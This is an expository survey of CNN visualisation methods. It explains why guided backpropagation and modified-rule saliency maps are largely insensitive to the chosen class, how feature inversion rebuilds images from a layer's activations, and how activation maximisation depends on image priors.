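Every filter in the sum points at least partly in the direction of the patch, since otherwise its response would not be positive. Its sideways part can point either way with equal probability, so with many filters the sideways parts cancel and the shared direction remains. If the weights have a standard deviation of c, the average contribution of a filter, counting the blocked ones as zero, is

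(c / √(2π)) · p / ‖p‖,

where ‖p‖ is the length of p as a vector. The factors max(vᵢ, 0) do not disturb this result, because they are never negative and are independent of the filters. They have the same average for every logit, so the choice of class drops out. The true gradient uses vᵢ itself, which is negative as often as positive. The shared direction then cancels as well, and only noise remains.

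The last step puts the patches back in their places and adds them where they overlap. Dividing by ‖p‖ gives every patch the same length, so the sum matches the photograph only if all patches had about the same length before the division. Nie and colleagues assume this and ignore the image borders. In a real photograph, faint areas would come out stronger, relative to the rest of the image, than they were.

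#### How many filters it takes

The number of filters needed for an average error of ε grows roughly as P/ε², where P is the number of weights in a filter. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires about 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters. Nie and colleagues estimate an upper limit in the thousands. This is conservative, because guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the cat in their experiment with an untrained VGG-16, whose first layer has only 64 filters.

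Each filter has few weights because its connections are local, covering only a small patch of the input. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit has a weight for every pixel value, which makes 12,288 weights for a 64×64 colour image. With that many weights, the same formula requires more than a million hidden units. Nie and colleagues tried 70,000, and the picture was still worse than the one from a CNN with 64 filters. So the clear pictures depend on how CNNs are built, even before any training.

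#### Why the deconvnet needs max-pooling

The deconvnet leaves out the forward ReLU's mask, so the filters that responded negatively also enter the sum. If the four reversed filters in the example above have the same class weights as the originals, the deconvnet adds (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the "boat" total, which becomes (0, 0). In the random network, the deconvnet produces noise.

Max-pooling largely restores the missing mask. It selects the largest response in each window, which is usually positive, and the switch sends the returning signal only to that position. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the deconvnet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise. Max-pooling is an imperfect substitute for the mask because a window may contain no positive response or more than one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfection causes the texture-like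 pattern often visible in deconvnet pictures. The masking effect of max-pooling is also consistent with the deconvnet's failure in the network without max-pooling.

### From random weights to trained ones

Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deep random networks by showing that the signal reaching the first layer still behaves approximately like independent random weights. They acknowledge that the analysis does not directly apply to trained networks, whose filters no longer point evenly in all directions, and offer a less formal, two-part argument for those networks.

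Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them and disappear from the visualisation. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the photograph that keeps the object's outlines but loses much of the background. Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel the value of its left-hand neighbour. The pictures looked similar, but the edge detector kept background edges that guided backpropagation had removed. Training therefore affects the picture, even though the choice of class barely does.

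The other part is meant to explain why the class has so little effect. Nie and colleagues picked two units at random in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were nearly identical. They infer that every unit in this layer sends back almost the same picture. The class only changes the proportions in which these pictures are mixed, and none of the proportions are negative, so the result would always be the same. But two units can have identical histograms even if their large weights belong to quite different inputs, so the evidence that the pictures are similar comes more from the experiments than from the histograms. In one experiment, guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture whether the fully connected layers had trained or random weights.

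In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved that the theorem holds even if the weights are not normally distributed, as long as the filters are equally likely to point in any direction. They tested this on VGG-16 with three kinds of random weights. Weights drawn evenly from a ring, which are equally likely to point in any direction, reproduced the input about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn independently from between −1 and 1, which point towards the diagonals more often, did much worse and distorted the colours.

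Their proof covers one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they add a theorem that requires the filters in a layer to be perpendicular to one another and equal in length. Random weights nearly meet this condition, but measurements show that the trained weights of VGG-16 do not. The trained network's pictures matched the input less closely, keeping the outline of a bird but losing leaves and branches. Input recovery therefore remains unproven for trained networks, although the experiments suggest that it occurs.

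Nie and colleagues regard the maps as unrelated to the network's decision. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that the maps show the information the network used, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for pixels. As evidence, they fed guided backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 as if they were photographs. When the network made the same decision from the map alone, that decision was more likely to be correct. But a partial copy of a photograph would often be enough for a classifier to reach the same decision, whatever had determined the original one. A map that looks the same for "tabby" and for an unrelated class also cannot show which parts of the cat counted towards "tabby".

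### How little the chosen unit matters

The same weakness appears when the deconvnet is used for its original purpose, characterising units inside the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, point out that the backward pass has two inputs, the choice of unit and the record of the forward pass. This record consists of the max-pooling switches and, for guided backpropagation and the true gradient, the ReLU masks.

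To separate the effect of the unit from that of the forward-pass record, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record fixed and changed the unit. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from a randomly chosen unit, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The resulting images barely differed, especially when the backward pass started from the deepest layers.

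Much of what Zeiler and Fergus's projections seemed to reveal about a feature map may therefore have come from the choice of photographs. They had searched a large collection for the photographs that activated the feature map most strongly, and those photographs alone show a great deal about what it responds to. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and its switches and masks change with the image.

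Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried eight combinations of rules for the ReLU and max-pooling. Rectifying the backward signal was necessary to recover object edges. The pooling switches mattered less. With guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, the object was still recognisable when every switch pointed to the centre of its window. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' emphasis on the backward ReLU.

The two papers disagree, however, about the true gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that its maps, too, hardly depended on the chosen unit. They concluded that the gradient highlights whatever foreground object the network has detected, and that choosing another class cannot shift the highlight to a different object. Nie and colleagues cite the same paper for the opposite claim, that gradient maps are very sensitive to the class. Both sets of observations may be correct. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged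 the maps by eye, while Nie and colleagues measured distances between them pixel by pixel, and a grainy map can change at every pixel while its bright region stays over the same object.

Sharper maps were not better at finding that object either. Mahendran and Vedaldi used each method to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 ImageNet photographs, with a colour-segmentation program completing the outlines. They scored the overlap between the predicted and the true area as a percentage of the two areas combined. With AlexNet, the true gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and the deconvnet 48.3%. Replacing the map with the same blob for every photograph scored 46.3%. The segmentation program seemed to work better with diffuse maps than with thin outlines, so the small gap between the gradient and guided backpropagation is weak evidence of which is more faithful. The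 deconvnet's low score is harder to explain this way, as it was only two percentage points above the blob's.

### Why later layers lose their influence

Class-insensitive maps also come from methods that do not use the deconvnet's rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced many of these cases to a property of matrix multiplication. The methods in question include deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one common version of LRP. All of them use the z⁺ rule, which divides a unit's relevance (its share of the class score) among the units below it, but counts only positive contributions. If hᵢ is the activation of lower unit i and wᵢⱼ is its weight into upper unit j, then unit i receives the fraction

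max(wᵢⱼhᵢ, 0) / Σₖ max(wₖⱼhₖ, 0).

These fractions form a matrix for each layer, and the backward pass multiplies the matrices together. None of their entries is negative, so every step is a kind of averaging. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit gives 0.7 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.3 to the other. Class A starts with all its relevance on the left unit, (1, 0), and class B with all of it on the right, (0, 1). After one layer, the relevance is (0.7, 0.3) for A and (0.3, 0.7) for B, and after two it is (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58). After five layers, it is about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), and the maps for the two classes look the same.

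Sixt and colleagues proved this for long products of non-negative matrices, apart from special cases such as matrices that keep two units' shares entirely separate. If the columns of a non-negative matrix are drawn as arrows, they all lie in one quadrant and form a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives mixtures of these arrows, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows from layer to layer until it is effectively a single line. The product is then a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The final layer, which decides the class, can therefore change only the scale or sign of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes differences of scale.

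A real network has a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close the methods come to converging. On 200 images, they replaced the relevance at the top of the network with random vectors and sent these back through the layers. They then compared the vectors' directions lower down using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. On VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, most methods reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for the z⁺ version of LRP exceeded 0.999999. The methods that converged produced almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class.

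DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that did not converge. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but at each layer negative weights transfer relevance from one to the other. Opposing contributions can therefore still cancel, which prevents the steady averaging. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the transfers, after which DeepLIFT converged too. The basic version of LRP did not converge either, but in ReLU networks it is the same as gradient times input, so they do not count it as a modified rule.

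The theorem covers neither guided backpropagation nor the deconvnet. Their extra ReLU depends on the backward signal, so the backward pass is no longer a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues treat the failure of these methods as a different kind and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues want one explanation for both groups of methods. They object that scrambling the top layers hardly changes the maps, while deleting most of the connections there changes them a lot. This is a problem for a theory in which the top layers have no influence, but Sixt and colleagues claim only that the influence shrinks with each layer, and more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

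Several researchers had noticed the class-insensitivity earlier and proposed fixes. One fix uses the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and keeps a modified rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps then changed with the upper layers, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change mostly made whole regions brighter or darker without altering the details inside them. Another fix subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. The result depends on the class, but it is a small difference between two nearly identical maps.

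Sixt and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard test photographs usually show one kind of object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for the correct class. Guided backpropagation has not regained its reputation since. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey cite it as their example of a modified rule that fails sanity checks, which test whether scrambling the network's weights changes the map.

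## Inverted representations: rebuilding an image from a layer's activations

Inversion starts from the activations of a single layer, called the code, and produces an image whose activations at that layer match the code. Unlike the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, it does not reuse other records of the forward pass, such as the pooling switches. Any resemblance between the image and the original photograph must therefore come from the code or the image prior, and it is often hard to tell which.

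### Searching for a match

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations come close to the target. Their objective is the one given earlier for inversion, with the image prior split into two parts. Apart from a scaling factor, they minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α · R_α(x) + λ_V · R_V(x).

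The constants λ_α and λ_V set the weights of the two parts of the prior. R_α is the alpha-norm, which keeps pixel values within a normal range:

R_α(x) = Σ |x_i|^α, with α = 6,

where x_i is the pixel's difference from the average. Doubling the difference makes the penalty 64 times as large, so the alpha-norm restrains extreme pixels and hardly affects ordinary ones.

R_V is the total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

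R_V(x) = Σ_ij ((x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²)^(β/2).

The exponent β determines how the penalty for a sharp edge compares with the penalty for a gradual slope. Suppose a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 4. With β = 1, the penalty is 4 whether the row rises in a single jump or in four steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 16 for the single jump but still 4 for the four steps, so the search tends to produce gentle slopes.

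With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained isolated spikes. Pooling and other subsampling steps make the code depend on scattered positions in the image, and the penalty for giving one position an unusual value is lowest when the image changes sharply around a tiny spot. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

The prior also decides between images that match the code equally well. In the toy network, both of these images give a pooled output of 5:

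```
original      smoother image
0  2  1       0  2.5  2.5
0  3  1       0  2.5  2.5
1  1  0       0  2.5  2.5
```

With β = 2, the total variation is 26 for the original and 18.75 for the smoother image. The smoother image would therefore score better in the search, although the code came from the original.

### What AlexNet's layers retain

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs outside its training set. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original photograph's, divided by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it was 8.5% for the last layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores.

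Reconstructions from the first few layers recovered almost the whole photograph. Those from the other convolutional layers were still photographic but became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers, which have 4,096 units each, contained parts similar but not identical to those in the original. Some of these parts were still recognisable in reconstructions from the class scores. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern that belonged to no ImageNet class also kept its distinctive features at every layer.

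The same method works on part of a layer. AlexNet's early layers contain two separate groups of filters. Inverting one group gave mostly blurred colour, while inverting the other gave mostly fine differences between light and dark. Nothing in the network's design or training explicitly encouraged this split between colour and fine detail.

Starting the search from different noise produces different reconstructions from the same activations, and the differences indicate what the layer has discarded. For a photograph of a flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers showed several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and sizes. Those layers evidently kept little information about how many flamingos there were or where they stood.

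Reconstructions could also differ because some searches got stuck before finding a good match. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs in their 2016 follow-up. The standard deviation of the matching error was about 0.02 or less, except with the strongest prior, which they used for the deepest layers. With a suitable prior for each layer, the network usually put more than 80% of the reconstructions in the same class as the original photograph. Four reconstructions of an abstract painting from a deep layer of VGG-16 had the same texture but different edges, corners and colours.

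### Learning the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn codes back into images. Their up-convolutional network repeatedly enlarges a small grid of numbers and filters the result. To invert AlexNet's class scores, it converts the 1,000 scores into a 4×4 grid with many channels, then doubles the grid's width and height five times to reach 128×128 pixels.

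They trained it on ImageNet photographs and their codes. If φ is the code of a photograph x and f(φ) is the network's picture, training minimises the expected squared difference between the pixels:

E ‖x − f(φ)‖².

When several photographs share a code, their average gives the smallest error. For example, if a pixel has the value 0 in half of them and 10 in the other half, guessing 5 gives an expected squared error of 25, while guessing 0 or 10 gives 50. An ideal network would therefore return

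f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀],

which is the average of all natural images with the code φ₀, weighted by how likely each one is. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. Its blur shows where the matching images differ, so a single picture reveals some of the invariance that the first method reveals through several. However, a blurred flamingo does not show which positions and poses went into the average.

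The learned inverse takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with about 6 seconds for the search. However, each layer needs its own network, and the deeper ones took up to 60 passes through the training data to train. The learned inverse also does not need the gradient of the features, so it can invert hand-designed features that gradient descent cannot invert.

At high layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method produces sharper images but gets colour and position wrong, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's produces blurred images that keep the colours and rough positions of large objects. The pixel error in Dosovitskiy and Brox's images roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one.

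Some of the blur comes from training AlexNet to classify. When Dosovitskiy and Brox let AlexNet's weights change to help with reconstruction, the images rebuilt from the higher layers became much more accurate. Those layers can therefore hold more detail than they do after training for classification.

### The blue apple

Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to make green and blue versions, and inverted AlexNet's class scores for each. The reconstructions had the right colours. Changing the hue also affected the classification, so the network used colour to some extent.

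The blue apple is the most informative case because its colour must have come from the class scores. A network trained on ordinary photographs could learn to paint apples red or green without any colour information in the scores, but it would not learn to paint one blue.

Most of the information about the image was spread across the low scores for hundreds of wrong classes. Setting the five highest scores to zero changed the reconstruction little, while keeping only those five changed it a lot. In the first fully connected layer, almost all the information was in which units were active. The reconstruction stayed nearly the same when Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every nonzero activation with one fixed value.

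### Green grass from a grey code

Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted three kinds of hand-designed features, which older vision systems used instead of learned ones. They computed these features from greyscale photographs, so the features contained no colour information, but they trained the inverse networks to produce colour images.

The networks often coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly. They left some areas grey, such as people, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. They had learned from the training photographs that grass is usually green, and they detected its texture in the greyscale features. This learned association is also an image prior, although nobody wrote it as a formula.

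The networks for the three kinds of features usually produced similar colours. This similarity is no evidence that the codes contained the colours, since all three networks were trained on the same photographs.

Reconstructions from HOG features showed a similar effect with brightness. HOG records the directions of edges and removes most information about absolute brightness. Making the input ten times brighter or darker hardly changed the reconstruction, yet dark regions in ordinary photographs still came out dark. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the network inferred brightness from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene.

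If a lawn reconstructed from AlexNet's activations is green, the colour could therefore come from the activations or from the inverse network. Recolouring the lawn in the original photograph would help to show which, as recolouring the apple did.

### Does the picture match the code?

Zhang and Zhu object that up-convolutional networks, unlike gradient-based methods, "cannot mathematically ensure" that the picture reflects what the CNN represents. The toy network shows why. These two images both have a pooled output of 5, but their average does not:

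```
edge on the left    edge on the right    average
0  2.5  2.5         0  0  2.5            0  1.25  2.5
0  2.5  2.5         0  0  2.5            0  1.25  2.5
0  2.5  2.5         0  0  2.5            0  1.25  2.5
```

The average contains two weaker edges, and its pooled output is 2.5. So even a perfectly trained inverse network can produce a picture that the original network would encode quite differently.

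Dosovitskiy and Brox measured this mismatch in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). They fed reconstructions from AlexNet's first fully connected layer back into AlexNet and compared the codes. In the table, 100% is the average distance between two different test photographs.

| Method | Distance from the original photograph | Distance from the original code |
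|---|---|---|
| Search with a hand-made prior | 80% | 19% |
| Network trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Network trained on pixel error, feature error and realism | 55% | 48% |

The network trained on pixel error alone uses the same kind of loss as the 2015 method. Its pictures were the closest to the original photographs, but their codes were not much closer to the originals' codes than those of unrelated photographs were. When Dosovitskiy and Brox repeatedly encoded and reconstructed its pictures, the results quickly drifted away from the original image.

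The third network was also trained to match AlexNet's features and to produce images that a separate network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, would classify as real. Its pictures were sharper and changed little over several rounds of encoding and reconstruction. When feature matching was left out of the training, the pictures were sharp but showed objects that were not in the original photograph, and when the separate network was left out, they were very noisy.

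Zhang and Zhu's criticism is therefore correct if "reflects" means that the picture would produce the same activations. The expected pre-image instead shows what someone who knew the activations and was familiar with ordinary photographs could infer about the original. A blurred average can show this well even if it would produce different activations.

### Do hand-made priors escape the problem?

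Mahendran and Vedaldi's method minimises the mismatch directly and reports how much remains. Its prior contains no information about grass or apples, so it cannot add green based on how such objects usually look. These are advantages, but a good match does not make the picture unique or complete.

When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the prior, the search still matched the codes very accurately, but the pictures barely resembled natural images. They chose the strength of the prior partly by how the pictures looked. Making the total-variation weight a hundred times larger raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8% for the first convolutional layer, but only from 5.3% to 8.5% for the class scores. For the class scores, the choice between a noisy picture and a smooth one therefore depended very little on the code.

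In the 2016 follow-up, 13 volunteers compared reconstructions and chose those whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularisation at every layer tested, and strong regularisation for very deep layers. However, as with saliency maps, a reconstruction that is easy to understand is not necessarily faithful.

Hand-made priors can also hide information. When the search reconstructed images from AlexNet's high layers, it lost the objects' colours, although the apple experiment shows that colour reaches the class scores. One likely reason is that changing the colour changes the code only slightly, so a reconstruction with the wrong colour can still have a low matching error. A detail missing from a reconstruction may therefore still be present in the layer's activations.

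*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a limit that applies to every kind of prior. It studies super-resolution, the reconstruction of a detailed image from a small, coarse one. In one example, changing the condition of some buildings left the coarse image almost unchanged, and both detailed versions looked realistic. No method could tell from the coarse image alone which version was correct. In another example, removing a group of houses did change the coarse image, so any reconstruction consistent with the original coarse image had to show something similar to the houses in the same place. The same reasoning applies to a CNN's code, and it suggests checking any detail in a reconstruction by changing that detail in the photograph and seeing whether the code changes.

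### Inversion since 2024

Newer methods use much stronger priors. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) starts with a pretrained diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images, and trains an additional network to steer it with a classifier's last feature maps. Different noise gives different images, so the method samples possible originals instead of averaging them.

The inversion method was tested on 10,000 photographs by feeding the generated images back into the classifier. The cosine similarity between the original and new feature maps was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN. The classifier's top class for the photograph was among its top five for the generated image in 87% of cases with ResNet-50 and 94% with ConvNeXt.

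Those percentages are weaker evidence of accurate reconstruction than they seem. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model only the name and general category of a class, with no feature maps, ResNet-50 still put that class in its top five for 89% of the generated images. A generator can therefore score well on this test without recovering anything about a particular photograph except its class. The feature similarity is a more demanding measure, and for ResNet-50 it is low enough that the reconstructions could still contain a lot of invented detail.

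*Readout Representation* (2025) inverted VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, using a weaker prior called a deep image prior. This prior relies on the structure of an untrained network to favour natural-looking images, so it can't add learned colours. Reconstructions from early and middle layers stayed faithful even when the activations were substantially disturbed. A range of images can share the same activations, and this result shows that a range of activations can also lead back to nearly the same image.

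#### New versions of the apple test

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) recoloured objects in photographs and reconstructed the images from several stages of DETR, an object detector with a ResNet-50 followed by a transformer, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. A stop sign recoloured green was still green in reconstructions from DETR's ResNet-50 but red in those from later stages. In ViT's reconstructions, the changed colour remained visible at every stage tested.

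Rathjens and colleagues interpret this as DETR replacing an object's colour with a typical one. But the red could also have come from the inverse networks, which learned from ordinary stop signs and may have filled in a missing colour, like the green of the grass. Either way, the original colour had become hard to recover. A test without reconstructions supports this conclusion, since recolouring whole images did not affect DETR's detection performance but reduced ViT's accuracy.

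In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) changed a photograph's features rather than the photograph itself. They worked with SigLIP2, a transformer trained partly to match images with captions, and used 1,024 images to find how its features change when red and blue are swapped. A single orthogonal transformation, which preserves the lengths of the feature vectors, described the change well. When they applied it to the features of new photographs, their inverse network produced pictures with red and blue swapped. The inverse network had not been trained on swapped images, so its prior does not explain the unusual colours. They warn that an inverse network may still give implausible results for features unlike those in its training data.

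#### Going back to the photograph

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that matching an image's features cannot identify the original image, because many images match them and the starting point and the prior determine which one the search finds. When Shu ran the search on ResNet-50 from three random starts, the resulting images matched the target features about equally well, but none closely resembled the source photograph.

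Shu's alternative works backwards through the network in a single pass, using the gradients at the original photograph. At each stage, it converts the gradient signal into an estimate of the activations below, using a correction calculated from a set of example images. The method passed two checks related to the deconvnet's faults, giving an empty picture for a target of zero and different pictures for different channels.

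In a third check, Shu kept the method but took the gradients from another photograph, and the picture changed accordingly. Shu counts this as a success because the aim is to show what a feature extracts from a particular photograph. The result also means that some information from the photograph reaches the picture without passing through the chosen activations, so the picture cannot show how much those activations retain on their own.

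## Activation maximisation: synthesising the image a neuron prefers

Activation maximisation in its basic form synthesises an image without a source photograph. Most work on the method since 2009 has focused on image priors that keep the result from being noise.

### Climbing the gradient

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted something better than a collection of the training images that excite a unit most. Such a collection does not show what the images have in common or which part of each one mattered. They searched among all images x of a fixed length instead:

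x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here h(x) is the unit's total input before its nonlinearity, ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector, and ρ is the average length of the training images. The search starts from random pixels. It then takes a step along the gradient of h and rescales the image to length ρ, repeating these two steps until h(x) stops rising.

These networks were small, had no convolutional layers, and had learned without labels from handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of natural images. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a CNN trained on ImageNet, where the labels told them which output unit stood for which class. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty:

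argmax_I S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

S_c is the logit for class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on bright and dark pixels. The search starts from an image of zeros, which for this network represents the average training image.

One step in the toy network shows how the two terms interact. Take the four pixels under the winning filter position, with 0 now standing for average brightness. The "boat" logit is 0.4 times the right column's sum minus the left column's. With λ = 0.1, the gradient of the objective at each pixel is 0.4 times the filter weight, minus 0.2 times the pixel's current value:

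```
start      gradient       after one step    after many steps
0  1       -0.4  0.2      -0.4  1.2         -2  2
0  1       -0.4  0.2      -0.4  1.2         -2  2
```

The step raises the logit from 0.8 to 1.28 and the penalty from 0.2 to 0.32. The pixels settle at −2 and 2, where the gradients of the logit and the penalty cancel. A smaller λ would give the same pattern with more contrast.

The final image is the filter multiplied by two. Erhan and colleagues point out that the best image for any first-layer unit is proportional to its filter, so in that layer the method only recovers weights we could inspect directly. It becomes useful in deeper layers, whose weights do not correspond to pixels.

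Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points and got roughly the same pattern for most units, and that pattern excited few other units. They had expected the search to get stuck at different local maxima, because a deep unit's response is a complicated function of the image. When they moved from 12×12 patches to 20×20, the results no longer agreed, and they suspected that the method had worked before only because the smaller images were so simple.

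### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a probability can also rise when other scores fall. In the two-class toy network, the derivative of p, the probability of "boat", is p(1 − p) with respect to the "boat" logit and −p(1 − p) with respect to the "horse" logit, which gives 0.20 and −0.20 at p = 0.73. A search that maximises p therefore gains as much from removing evidence of a horse as from adding evidence of a boat. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

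*Feature Visualization* offers a second possible explanation, which is that the softmax makes the search harder. With 1,000 classes and a blank image, p is about 0.001, so its slope with respect to the logit is also about 0.001, compared with 1 for the logit itself. Maximising the logarithm of p raises the slope to 0.999. But this didn't seem to improve the pictures, which is evidence against the flat slope being the main problem.

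### High scores for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that an image can score highly without being recognisable. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet gave a chosen class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images more recognisable and the network slightly less confident.

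Nguyen and colleagues also found such images without the gradient, using an evolutionary algorithm that changes images at random and keeps those with the highest scores. When it changed pixels independently, it reached a confidence of at least 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When it used an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

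Their leading explanation is that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes. The region of image space on the "starfish" side of those boundaries can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and nothing keeps a search for the highest score within the smaller region.

The evolved images still contained some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Some of their content was specific to one network. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top class for 64.4% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in the same class for only 6.1%. An image synthesised without a prior therefore mixes features of the class with quirks of the network, and a viewer can't easily separate them.

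#### Why the noise is so fine

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, suggest one reason why fine patterns dominate. In the first layer of a CNN, filters for coarse edges respond much more strongly to photographs than filters for fine edges. The five coarsest filters have an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds needs larger weights on the fine filters to give them comparable influence. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so it favours fine detail.

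*Feature Visualization* instead suggests that the cause is pooling and filters that skip positions, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Both explanations could be true, but neither has been established.

### Hand-made priors

Yosinski and colleagues built their prior into the search. After each gradient step of size η, an operation r makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x),

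where a is the unit's activation. They tested four operations:

- Decay multiplies every pixel by a number just below 1, which has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty and stops a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur removes fine patterns, but softens real edges as well.
- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel can raise the activation a little, so without clipping the search fills the background too.
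- Clipping by contribution does the same to pixels that hardly affect the activation, using gradient times input to estimate the effect of removing each one.

They drew 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the pictures and kept four. Their favourite combination, which they used for most of their published pictures, had a tiny amount of decay, a blur every four steps and no clipping. Another, which set half of the pixels to zero, reduced the "gorilla" picture to a sparse set of regions. The network and the unit were the same, so the difference in style came entirely from the prior.

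Total variation, described with inversion, discourages fine patterns while blurring edges less than a Gaussian blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined it with a limit on brightness and with jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. Jitter discourages patterns that depend on exact alignment. If pixels alternate between equally dark and bright values, a shift of one pixel turns the pattern into its own negative. A filter at a fixed position that responded with 5 would now respond with −5, so the responses cancel out over many shifts. Jitter has less effect on a broad patch of colour, which hardly changes when it moves by one pixel.

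*Feature Visualization* extends this to small rotations and changes of scale. Its standard recipe runs for 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The image has to activate the unit under all these changes, as a real object usually would.

#### Searching among waves

The same recipe also searches over waves instead of individual pixels. Any image is a sum of coarse and fine waves, and the Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each. The search adjusts a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a fixed factor w to get the wave's coefficient, w · z. The factor is larger for coarse waves because photographs contain much more energy in them than in fine ones.

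The chain rule multiplies the gradient for z by w, and converting z back to the wave multiplies the step by w again, so a plain gradient step moves each wave in proportion to w². If w is 1 for a coarse wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the same gradient moves the coarse wave 100 times as far. For colour, the recipe similarly adjusts combinations that vary independently in photographs, rather than red, green and blue separately.

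This change of coordinates alters the route the search takes but, unlike a penalty, does not change which image is best. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently favours it. The route matters in practice because the search stops long before it converges. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it towards different images. They still seemed to reduce the fine noise with every other constraint switched off.

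### Generators as priors

Hand-made priors limit brightness and fine detail, but they have no information about what objects look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network to supply this. They took the inverse network that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to turn AlexNet-type activations into realistic photographs. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjusted the code y that the generator G turns into an image:

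ŷ = argmax_y Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

Φ_h is the response of unit h in the network under study. The gradient runs back through that network to the image, then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and the search can only find images that the generator can produce. The method also keeps each number in the code within the range that photographs normally produce, which greatly improved the images.

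Codes from convolutional layers produced images of repeated fragments, while codes from the first fully connected layer produced whole scenes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area of the image, so nothing in the search determines, for example, whether the image contains one robin or four.

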